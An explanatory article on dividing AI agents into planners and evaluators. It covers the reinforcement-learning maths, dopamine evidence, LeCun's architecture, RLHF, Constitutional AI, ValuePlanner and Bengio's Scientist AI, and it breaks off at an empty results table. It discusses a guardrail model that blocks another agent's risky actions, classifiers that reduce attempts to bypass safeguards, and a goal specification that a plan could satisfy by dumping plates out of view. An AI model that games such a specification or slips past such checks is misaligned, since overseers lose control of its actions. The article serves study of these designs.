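# Separate planners and evaluators in AI agents, and what brain evidence says about them

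## What planners, evaluators and values are

An AI agent is a system that picks actions to reach a goal. Engineers often build one from a *planner*, which proposes courses of action and searches among them, and an *evaluator*, which scores states, outcomes or plans. This division is attractive because, if the evaluator contains the agent's values and the planner contains its abilities, people can correct the values without damaging the abilities, and can make the agent more capable without changing what it pursues. Whether this works depends partly on mathematics and partly on facts, some of which come from studying the human brain. For example, some patients with frontal damage reason well but still choose badly.

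### The parts of an agent

Take a household robot that has to clear a table after dinner.

- Its *world model* predicts what will follow from an action. For the plan "carry everything in one stack" it gives a 20% chance that the wine glass breaks. It contains nothing about whether a broken glass is bad.
- Its planner brings up candidate plans, such as one stack or two trips, and compares what the other parts return for each.
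- Its *reward function* is the rule that says how good each outcome is in itself. Suppose it gives 10 points for a cleared table and takes off 1 point per trip and 30 for a broken glass.
- Its *critic* is a trained network that estimates the total future reward to expect from a state, for example from standing at the sink with half the plates gone.

The reward function and the critic are both evaluators. So is a *reward model*, a trained network used in place of a reward function when nobody can write one down.

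Suppose that making two trips cuts the risk of breakage to 1%. One stack then has an expected score of 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 30 = 3, and two trips have 10 − 2 − 0.01 × 30 = 7.7, so the robot makes two trips. If it considered only the most likely result, in which nothing breaks, it would choose the single stack by 9 to 8. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that a rational planner should maximise expected utility over everything it believes possible, not only over the most likely course of events.

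Clearing a table takes many steps, and each changes what the robot can do next. *Reinforcement learning* is a class of methods for such problems, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. What it learns is a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the choice of the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the resulting rule for picking an action $u$ in a state $x$:

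$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_u \left[ R(x,u) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x,u)} \left[ V^*(x') \right] \right]$$

$R$ is the reward function. The world model provides $p$, the probability of each next state $x'$. $V^*(x')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $x'$ onward if it acts as well as possible, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

Goals enter the rule through $R$ and beliefs through $p$, so one can change without the other. If the robot gets a better gripper, so that the stack breaks the glass only 2% of the time, the single stack scores 8.4 against 7.7 for two trips. If the robot instead keeps the old gripper but is told that the glasses are cheap, with a penalty of 3 instead of 30, the single stack scores 8.4 against 7.97. The robot switches to the single stack in both cases, first because of a new belief and then because of a new goal.

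In *Agentic World Modeling*, a 2026 survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues turn this feature of the formula into a design principle. They call the world model "descriptive" and the planner "normative". They argue that combining the two hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from wrong objectives or search, and stops engineers from reusing one world model with many planners. Yann LeCun's 2022 architecture for autonomous machines also has separate modules for the world model and the cost, his term for what an evaluator computes.

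Definitions of planners, evaluators and world models overlap. Chu and colleagues use "planner" for a wide category that includes the policy, the value function and the search procedure, so the term leaves open whether the part that proposes plans is separate from the part that scores them. They also grant that engineers typically train dynamics and policy together, and maintain only that the *roles* stay distinct. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a function that returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward, which puts a copy of the evaluator inside the supposedly descriptive part. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes simulators and planners as functions that are "neither isolated modules nor mutually exclusive model classes".

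The discount factor is also hard to classify. Chu and colleagues place it outside the world model, next to the reward function. Murphy interprets it in two ways. It gives more weight to early rewards, which looks like a preference, and it reflects an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability $1-\gamma$, which is a belief. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and for 0.84 if it takes 17. The calculation is the same whether the designer prefers earlier rewards or expects that the agent might stop early, for example because its battery fails.

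### Three claims that "separate" can make

*Structural separation* means that the planner and evaluator are different components with a defined connection. An engineer can check for it by reading a robot's code to see whether a plan goes into the evaluator and a score comes out.

*Independent change* means that people can alter an agent's values without altering its abilities, and vice versa. If altering one also alters the other, the values and abilities are *entangled*.

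A *value-neutral planner* favours no outcome until an evaluator has scored it. All the preference in the system then comes from the evaluator.

The first of these does not imply the other two, as the robot example shows. Suppose the robot's world model, planner and reward function are three separate files, so they are clearly structurally separate. The robot trains for a year on the reward function above. Then a baby arrives, and the owner replaces the reward function with one that penalises noise.

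The world model may be of little use for the new goal. Some training methods, which *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) lists under value-aware model learning and value equivalence, require a model to be accurate only where values depend on it. A model trained that way on the old rewards has learned about grip, weight and breakage, but nothing in its training required it to learn that cutlery clatters. Ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect. Chu and colleagues point out that an agent's experience makes its world model more accurate in the regions that matter for its decisions, and those regions depend on the agent's goal.

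The swap left the world model unchanged, so the robot lost nothing stored there. But it cleared tables well by the old standard and clears them badly by the new one, which means its competence was never general enough to work with a different evaluator.

Entanglement can also run in the other direction. Suppose the evaluator is a network that takes the world model's internal description of the scene as input. If engineers retrain the world model to handle glass better, that description changes, and the evaluator may give the same kitchen a different score even though its own weights haven't changed.

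The planner has a bias of its own. A robot can clear twelve objects from a table in 479,001,600 different orders, even without counting the ways of stacking them, so the planner can propose only a few plans. After a year of training, it proposes the kind that used to score well, which is to clear the table in two full loads. The quietest plan might be to carry the cutlery piece by piece. The new evaluator would rank that plan first, but the planner almost never proposes it, and the evaluator can only select from the plans it receives. So the old reward function still shapes what the robot does, even though it has been removed from the code. Proposing plans at random would remove the bias, but the robot would then spend nearly all its time on useless plans.

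Independent change can also be possible, at least in part, without structural separation. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, which are single networks that take a goal as input along with the current state. Such a network need not contain a distinct evaluator when it acts, but its user can still change what it pursues by changing the input, within the range of goals its training covered.

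The same questions arise for language models, though less neatly. A *language model* is a network that predicts the next piece of text. *Pretraining* trains it on a very large body of writing, with the text itself as the right answers, and gives it most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the same network with a smaller set of chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning against an evaluator. The evaluator may be a reward model that scores outputs by human preference, a verifier that checks solutions, or a second language model that acts as a judge and reasons in text. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* surveys all three. Some judges apply a *constitution*, a written list of principles.

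Fine-tuning a model for values changes weights that also hold its abilities, so the finished model has no structural separation between the two unless its builders add it. One common way to add it is best-of-*N* selection, in which the model writes *N* answers and a separate scorer picks one. The model is then the planner and the scorer is the evaluator, with a clear connection between them. The *N* answers are still not value-neutral, because the fine-tuned model wrote them.

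### Value estimates and values

In ordinary speech, a person's *values* are the standards by which outcomes count as good or bad for that person. In reinforcement learning and much of neuroscience, "value" means a *value estimate*, a prediction of how well things will go by a given standard. The robot's reward function is a standard, and its critic produces value estimates.

Gammelli and colleagues note that a state may bring little immediate reward and still have a high value, because it usually leads to states with high rewards. For example, holding an empty tray in its gripper brings the robot no reward but has a high value. They add that a value function has meaning only relative to a policy, since future reward depends on what the agent will do. If the robot tends to trip at the kitchen door, walking towards the door with a full tray has a low value. If it learns to step over the sill,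 that value rises, even though no standard has changed.

A value estimate therefore depends on goals, beliefs and skill, and the number alone does not show how much each contributes. The estimate for the single stack reached 8.4 both with a better gripper and with a lower penalty for broken glass, so somebody who read 8.4 off the critic could not tell which had changed. To find out, one has to change a fact and a standard separately. For example, if the robot learns that the glasses are unbreakable plastic, its estimate for the single stack should rise from 3 to 9 while the penalty for a broken glass stays at 30.

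Much of the evidence about brains and trained networks concerns only value estimates, which are forecasts. Good forecasting requires general ability, so we would expect value estimates to depend on the same machinery. If they do, the standards behind them may or may not depend on it too. Similarly, a researcher who finds a localised value signal has found where a forecast appears, but the standard may be set elsewhere.

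The best-known value-related signal in the brain illustrates this. *Temporal-difference learning*, a method that Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s, trains value estimates by comparing them at neighbouring moments. If an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic estimates the robot's future reward at 7.7 in the starting state. The first trip brings a reward of −1 and the glass wobbles, so the critic's estimate for the new state is only 6. With no discounting, the error is −1 + 6 − 7.7 = −2.7, and the learning rule lowers the estimate for the starting state. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that comparing successive estimates lets an agent learn from them even when no reward arrives.

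In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many midbrain neurons that release *dopamine*, a chemical messenger, behave much like this error term in macaques. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and kept firing at the same rate when a fully expected reward arrived. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, put the share that behaved this way at 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded.

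Later work tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue shown alongside it, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in that situation, the rats did learn about the second cue. The match with theory is not complete. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe dopamine neurons whose activity looks nothing like a prediction error, and dopamine release that climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. Even a perfect match would be evidence only about how the brain updates forecasts, because the equation takes $r$ as given and doesn't explain what makes food or juice rewarding.

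*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of value in human choice. *Experienced value* is the neural response to receiving or consuming a reward, *anticipated value* is the prediction of that experience, and *decision value* is the advantage of one option over another at the moment of choice. Anticipated value corresponds closely to a critic's output, and decision value to the comparison a planner makes between scores. Experienced value is closest to the reward itself, but a response that rises and falls with pleasure is still a measurement against some standard, and not necessarily the standard itself.

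Much of this work centres on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is active when people judge how much they want something. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* places the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex on the underside of the brain, just behind the eyes. *The prefrontal cortex* treats the two as one functional territory because both connect to the hypothalamus, which helps regulate bodily functions; the amygdala, which processes emotion; and the ventral striatum, a deeper structure that handles reward and punishment and receives dopamine from the midbrain.

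The border between the vmPFC and the orbitofrontal cortex is a matter of convention. According to *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Memory-Based Decision Making*, the vmPFC "is not an anatomically distinct area", and some researchers outline it by tissue type, others by patterns of activity in brain scans. Messimeris and colleagues count the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex as vmPFC, along with the lower parts of the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, because imaging and lesion studies have barely distinguished these regions. The same injury can therefore be called vmPFC damage in one study and orbitofrontal damage in another.

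## How current designs divide planning from evaluation

Engineers can choose where to divide an agent into parts, while anatomists have to find the divisions in a brain. Engineers have separated proposing solutions from checking them since the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. It assumed that a program can solve any problem if it can search through candidate solutions and test whether each one is good. This approach fell short because, as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses, most interesting problems have far too many candidates to search. Modern systems therefore use trained networks to suggest promising ones. These systems differ in what the evaluator contains and in whether it runs while the agent acts or only during training.

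### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from them.
- The *cost module* gives each state a single number, its *energy*, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. Lower is better.
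- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the *intrinsic cost* by hand, and training never changes it. For a robot it might include terms for damage, overheating and a low battery, and also social terms that make human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the intrinsic cost is the standard and the critic supplies value estimates. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, and suggests that people have a single world-model engine somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. The module adds the two parts together:

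$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

$IC_i$ are the intrinsic terms, $TC_j$ are the critic's terms, and the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. To train the critic, the agent takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost more accurately.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full tray to the sink. One planning cycle has seven steps:

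1. Perception encodes the scene, including a chair in the way, and the cost module records the present cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as walking fast and turning sharply around the chair.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states, in which the tray tilts at the turn.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. Say the total is 9, mostly because of the tilt.
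5. The actor calculates how the total would change if each action changed slightly, finds that a slower turn would lower it, and revises the plan. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the total stops falling, say at 4.
6. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions, then looks again and begins a new cycle.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, which later serve to train the critic.

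LeCun describes his design as structurally separating the planner from an evaluator that runs in every planning cycle. He expects one world model to serve many tasks, so the agent can reason about new situations by analogy with old ones. He also expects a robot with an objective to cope better with surprises than one with a preprogrammed behaviour, because it can look for another way to reach the objective. The design should also be easier to inspect, because an engineer can log the predicted states and the evaluator's scores for them, and see which term in the score decided between two plans.

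LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator sets the weight of each term, so the agent's values can still change even if the terms are fixed. If it gave human pain a weight of 0.01 while the robot hurried to finish a job, the term would still be in the code but would have almost no effect on the plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems. Steven Byrnes also criticizes the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

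The agent can also act without using the evaluator. Planning is slow, so LeCun adds a fast mode in which the agent acts directly on what it perceives, using a policy it has trained to copy the results of its planning. If engineers later changed the cost module, the policy would still reflect the old costs until the agent retrained it. LeCun also suggests that the policy could supply the starting point for the slow search, which could give the actor the same bias towards old plans as the table-clearing robot.

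### Planners built on LeCun's proposal

Researchers have since built parts of this design. Most use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), in which an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a predictor forecasts the embedding after an action. In 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate work despite its name, reviews this research and reports that such training lets robots manipulate objects without practising the specific task.

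These planners have a much simpler evaluator than LeCun's cost module. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the cost is the distance between its embedding and the embedding that the world model predicts for the end of the plan. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses embeddings of 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each, and its basic cost is the mean squared difference over all 327,680 numbers. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest costs and samples again near them. It then executes the first action of the best sequence and replans. Because the goal affects only the cost, a user can give the robot a new goal without retraining the encoder or world model, which is one of the gains LeCun promised.

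As with the table-clearing robot, retraining the world model can change the evaluator's scores, because the cost is a distance in the embedding space the world model learned. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes one such planner, LeWM, whose cost is the plain squared distance between embeddings. These distances may also rank plans badly. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that JEPA training optimises short-range prediction, while planning requires ranking futures by progress towards the goal. Plain distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't reflect that knocking a glass off a table is much easier than undoing the result.

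*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". To improve it, the paper shapes the embeddings so that distance approximates a state's value for reaching a given goal. This builds part of the evaluation into the world model, but not necessarily a preference among goals, because these values estimate how hard a goal is to reach and the user still picks the goal.

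According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models and raised 1.03 billion dollars in seed funding in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product within months. AMI Labs promises systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails", but its statement doesn't describe the guardrails. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes a stronger claim from LeCun, that people can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

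A planner that searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost is guaranteed to accomplish the goal only if its predictions are accurate and the cost measures what the user meant. If the goal is given as a photograph of an empty table, a plan that puts the plates on the floor outside the picture may have as low a cost as one that puts them in the sink.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

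*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses an evaluator to train the planner, and developers normally leave the evaluator out of the finished product. In LeCun and Manyika's summary, a language model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training makes the model favour the kind people rated highly.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a version with a separate reward model to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a single score $r$. The difference between two scores serves as a prediction of which answer people will prefer:

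$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

For example, an answer that scores 2 should beat an answer that scores 1 in 73% of comparisons. In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts against it. The penalty discourages the language model from drifting towards strange answers that happen to score well.

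The KL penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, so the trained model's behaviour combines them with the reward model's preferences. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal trained model still gives A 55% of the time.

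RLHF structurally separates planning from evaluation only during training. Its developers expect it to capture preferences that people can't write down as a rule but can often express by choosing the better of two answers. They also expect the reward model to extend a limited number of human judgements to any number of new answers. Changing the finished model's values is slow, because it requires collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model, and then training the language model again. The reward model also inherits biases from the language model it started as.

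Changing a model's values can also weaken some of its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced this decline by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

The separate reward model isn't essential either. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced *direct preference optimisation*, which optimises the same objective as RLHF but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate evaluator at any stage.

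### Constitutional AI

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the human judgements with written principles. Their method, *Constitutional AI*, has two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers give a helpful language model prompts that tend to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then instruct the same model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. In the example, the critique is that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the rewritten answer is a refusal. The researchers repeat this several times with other principles, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.

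The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a language model provides some of the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A language model reads both along with one principle and chooses between them as in a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gives the two answers, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the preference label. The researchers combine these labels with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and use that reward model to train the final language model.

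Bai and colleagues expect the principles to make the training objective easier to inspect. They also expect it to be faster to correct, because changing it doesn't require new human labels. This comes closer than anything in RLHF to a claim that the objective can be changed independently of the model, since a developer can edit a principle and run the process again. But developers still have to retrain the model for the edit to affect it.

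The labels also depend on the language model that interprets the constitution. Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Larger models chose correctly more often, and reasoning step by step helped. A more capable judge may therefore produce different labels from the same constitution.

Both stages happen during training, but a constitution can also guide an evaluator at run time. In 2025 Anthropic introduced *constitutional classifiers*, separate networks that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples that language models wrote from a constitution listing permitted and forbidden content. In its automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Developers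 can update the classifiers without changing the language model's weights, so this is a clear example of an evaluator that can change independently. The example is narrow, though, because a filter can block an answer but can't give the model a different goal.

### ValuePlanner

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, ValuePlanner, in which proposal and evaluation both happen at run time. ValuePlanner operates in a simulated house and receives no instructions. It decides what to do using seven weights, which represent the importance of bodily security, environmental security, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Zhang and colleagues adapted this list from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values.

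The agent's objective is the sum, over its actions, of

$$\mathbf{w}^{T} \Delta \mathbf{V}$$

where $\Delta \mathbf{V}$ lists how much an action adds to each of the seven dimensions and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights. Suppose that playing a game adds 6 to hedonism and 1 to stewardship, while cleaning the kitchen adds 1 and 7. An agent with weights of 0.9 for hedonism and 0.2 for stewardship scores the game at 5.6 and the cleaning at 2.3. With the weights swapped, the scores are 2.1 and 6.5. The effects of the actions stay the same, and only the weights reverse the choice.

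A language model, the *generator*, reads the state of the house and the weights and proposes a list of subgoals, such as a cup full of water. A critic then assesses whether another list would gain more value, and the generator revises its proposal. This critic is also a language model and reviews plans in text, unlike a network that estimates future reward. After up to four rounds, Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, works out the actions that achieve each subgoal. After each success, the agent reconsiders the remaining subgoals.

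Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, which combined five sets of weights with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. A separate language model scored the results. ValuePlanner gained 17.08 units of value on average, against 11.91 for the best of four other agents, and used about 16 different types of action, while the others used at most 11. But the scoring model inferred the agents' weights from their behaviour about as accurately for ValuePlanner (0.80 on a rank-correlation measure) as for the others (0.75 to 0.81).

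The critic seems to account for most of the gain. The score was 12.42 with the generator alone, 14.61 with two rounds of criticism, and 17.08 with four. The standard deviations are large, between 4.7 and 7.2. Each round also gives the agent more computation, so the comparison can't show whether the agent benefited from a separate evaluator or from more time to revise. The step in which the agent reconsiders its remaining subgoals did not raise the score, since the agent reached 18.30 without it.

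There is better evidence that the weights can change independently. From the same starting condition, a "hedonist" agent chose leisure and a "steward" agent cleaned. People who saw only an agent's behaviour could also guess the order of its priorities better than chance. Zhang and colleagues present this independence as the formula's main attraction, because a user can give one agent many personalities by changing $\mathbf{w}$.

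The two roles are less separate than they appear in the system's diagram. The generator and the critic are the same language model, GPT-4.1, with different prompts and sampling settings, so they are likely to share blind spots. The generator also sees the weights before it proposes anything, so it isn't value-neutral even by design. Fast Downward is closer to value-neutral, since it searches for a way to reach whatever subgoal it receives. Zhang and colleagues call $\Delta \mathbf{V}$ objective because it doesn't depend on the weights, but the scores they report come from a language model that has to judge what counts as stewardship or enrichment.

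### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes furthest in removing goals from the world model. It proposes a *Scientist AI*, which explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act to bring anything about. Its world model takes in data and produces possible explanatory theories, each with a probability. A second part, the *inference machine*, answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories.

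One use is as a *guardrail*, a check on another AI agent that does have goals. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, T)$$

Suppose an agent that runs a laboratory proposes to heat a mixture. Under a theory with 95% probability, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under another, with 5% probability, the mixture would give off a toxic gas and the chance of harm is 60%. The average weighted by probability is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it.

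Bengio and colleagues say that the Scientist AI is structurally separate from the agent it checks, and that its world model favours no outcome. Human values enter through the definition of harm and the threshold, and people could change either without retraining the world model. The researchers expect to reuse the system for scientific research, where it could suggest explanations and help design experiments. They also expect more computing power to make its answers more accurate without giving it goals of its own.

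The guardrail does not make the agent value-neutral, because the agent still decides which actions to propose. The check also works only as long as "harm" in the world model matches what people mean by the word. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system, so it doesn't show how well a large trained model would stay free of goals.

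### Comparison of the designs

| Design | Evaluator | When it acts | Separation claimed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Fixed intrinsic cost and trained critic | Run time | Structural | One world model for many tasks |
| RLHF | Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Training | Structural, during training only | Standards that people can't write down as rules |
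| Constitutional AI | Language model that applies written principles, then a reward model | Training | Structural during training; partial independent change | Inspection, faster correction, fewer human labels |
| ValuePlanner | Language-model critic with seven value weights | Run time | Structural; independent change of the weights | Many personalities from one agent |
| Scientist AI | Estimated probability of harm, with a threshold | Run time | Structural; independent change; value-neutral world model | A check on other agents, reuse in science |

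## What the mathematics allows to be separated

A designer can write a reward function without knowing how the world works. For the table-clearing robot, "10 points for a full tray in the sink" is a complete rule whether the kitchen floor is dry or slippery. A critic estimates how much reward the robot will get, which depends on how slippery the floor is.

### The Bellman equation

For an agent with a fixed policy, the *Bellman equation* relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may come next:

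$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s) \, V(s')$$

$V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward. $R(s)$ is the average reward it collects on its next step from $s$, $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that this step leads to $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The rule for choosing the best action also contains a maximum over actions. Fixing the policy removes that maximum, as *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) notes, and makes the equation linear.

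Matrix algebra can then solve it for all states at once. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives, $V$ and $R$ are lists with one entry per state, and $P$ is a matrix whose rows hold the probabilities of each next state:

$$V = R + \gamma P V \quad \Rightarrow \quad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The exponent −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by $I - \gamma P$.

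Suppose the robot carries a tray from the hallway (A) to the kitchen doorway (B), and from there to the sink, where it earns 10 points and the episode ends. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The next step from B brings 10 points, so $V(B) = 10$. The next step from A brings nothing but leads to B, so $V(A) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The matrix solution gives the same values:

$$\begin{pmatrix} V(A) \\ V(B) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

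Then somebody waxes the kitchen floor. The robot now reaches the sink only half the time. Otherwise it drops the tray, and the episode ends with no reward. A full tray in the sink is still worth 10, but $V(B)$ falls to 5 and $V(A)$ to 4.5. The critic has to relearn both estimates, including the one for the hallway, where nothing has changed.

The $R$ in the matrix solution is not a pure standard either. It is an average over what may happen next, so its entry for B also fell from 10 to 5. To isolate the standard, one can attach the points to the outcome itself, in a list $r$ that says how much it is worth to arrive in each state. If $P$ also includes the sink as a state, then $R = Pr$ and

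$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} P r$$

Only $r$ contains no beliefs about what leads to what, and even $r$ requires a list of states that the designer can score.

A critic's estimates don't reveal the rewards behind them. Solving the equation for the rewards gives $R = (I - \gamma P)V$, so for any guess about $P$ there are rewards that would produce exactly the same values. Estimates of 9 and 10 fit the robot on the dry floor, but they would equally fit a robot that expects every episode to end after one step, with a reward of 9 points from the hallway and 10 from the doorway.

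### The successor representation

In 1993 Peter Dayan, who later co-wrote the paper on dopamine and prediction errors, proposed that an agent could store the two factors of value separately. His *successor representation* is the matrix

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

The power $P^n$ holds the probabilities of where the agent will be in $n$ steps. Each entry $M(s, s')$ is therefore the expected number of visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. For the robot, $M(A, B)$ is 0.9, because it will visit the doorway once, one step from now. Value is predicted visits times reward, $V = MR$. An agent can learn $M$ by temporal-difference learning, since $M$ obeys its own Bellman equation. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that visits to states take the place of rewards in this equation.

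This arrangement adjusts to a change in reward immediately. If the tray in the sink becomes worth 20 points, the robot multiplies again and gets $V(A) = 18$ without taking a step. An ordinary critic would need many new trips to reach that value, and a planner with a world model would have to search again. Murphy describes the successor representation as combining the critic's low computational demands with the planner's flexibility.

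A change in the world's dynamics requires relearning $M$. Suppose the reward is 10 again and the floor is dry, but the hallway door jams half the time and ends the trip. The true $M(A, B)$ is now 0.45 and the true $V(A)$ is 4.5. The robot will keep estimating 9 until it has made enough trips to correct $M$, whereas in a world model only one probability would need correcting. The discount factor is part of the predictions in $M$ rather than the rewards, so an agent that starts to give later rewards more weight also needs a new $M$.

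$M$ also depends on the policy, which limits how far a user can redirect the agent by changing $R$. Suppose the owner makes the balcony worth 50 points. The robot never goes there, so $M(A, \text{balcony})$ is 0, the new reward adds 0 × 50, and $V(A)$ stays at 9. *Predictive representations* also describes a version of $M$ with a separate prediction for each possible next action. This version would include the balcony if the robot could get there in one step. If getting there took two steps that the robot doesn't normally take, it would leave the balcony out, because its predictions are for a robot that returns to its old policy after the first step.

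$M$ contains no rewards, but it still reflects earlier ones because they shaped the policy whose visits it counts. This may help explain why rewards distort some of the brain's maps of space.

### Facts about the world in a game-playing critic

If accurate value estimates depend on the world's dynamics, a well-trained critic should reflect facts about its world even when trained to predict only reward. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for such facts in an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, gains 0.1 when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls. The researchers trained the agent, which has no separate world model, with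 *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common method that trains a policy and a critic together.

After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the critic and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then edited recorded situations, keeping everything else the same, and checked whether the critic's estimates followed the order that the game's rules imply. For example, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so the researchers made four versions of a situation: with both items, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. A critic that reflected the rule would give its highest estimate only when both were present, while one that just associated diamonds with points would give a high estimate whenever a diamond was in view. Random rankings would pass this test 25% of the time.

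| Test | Expected order of the estimates | Situations | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
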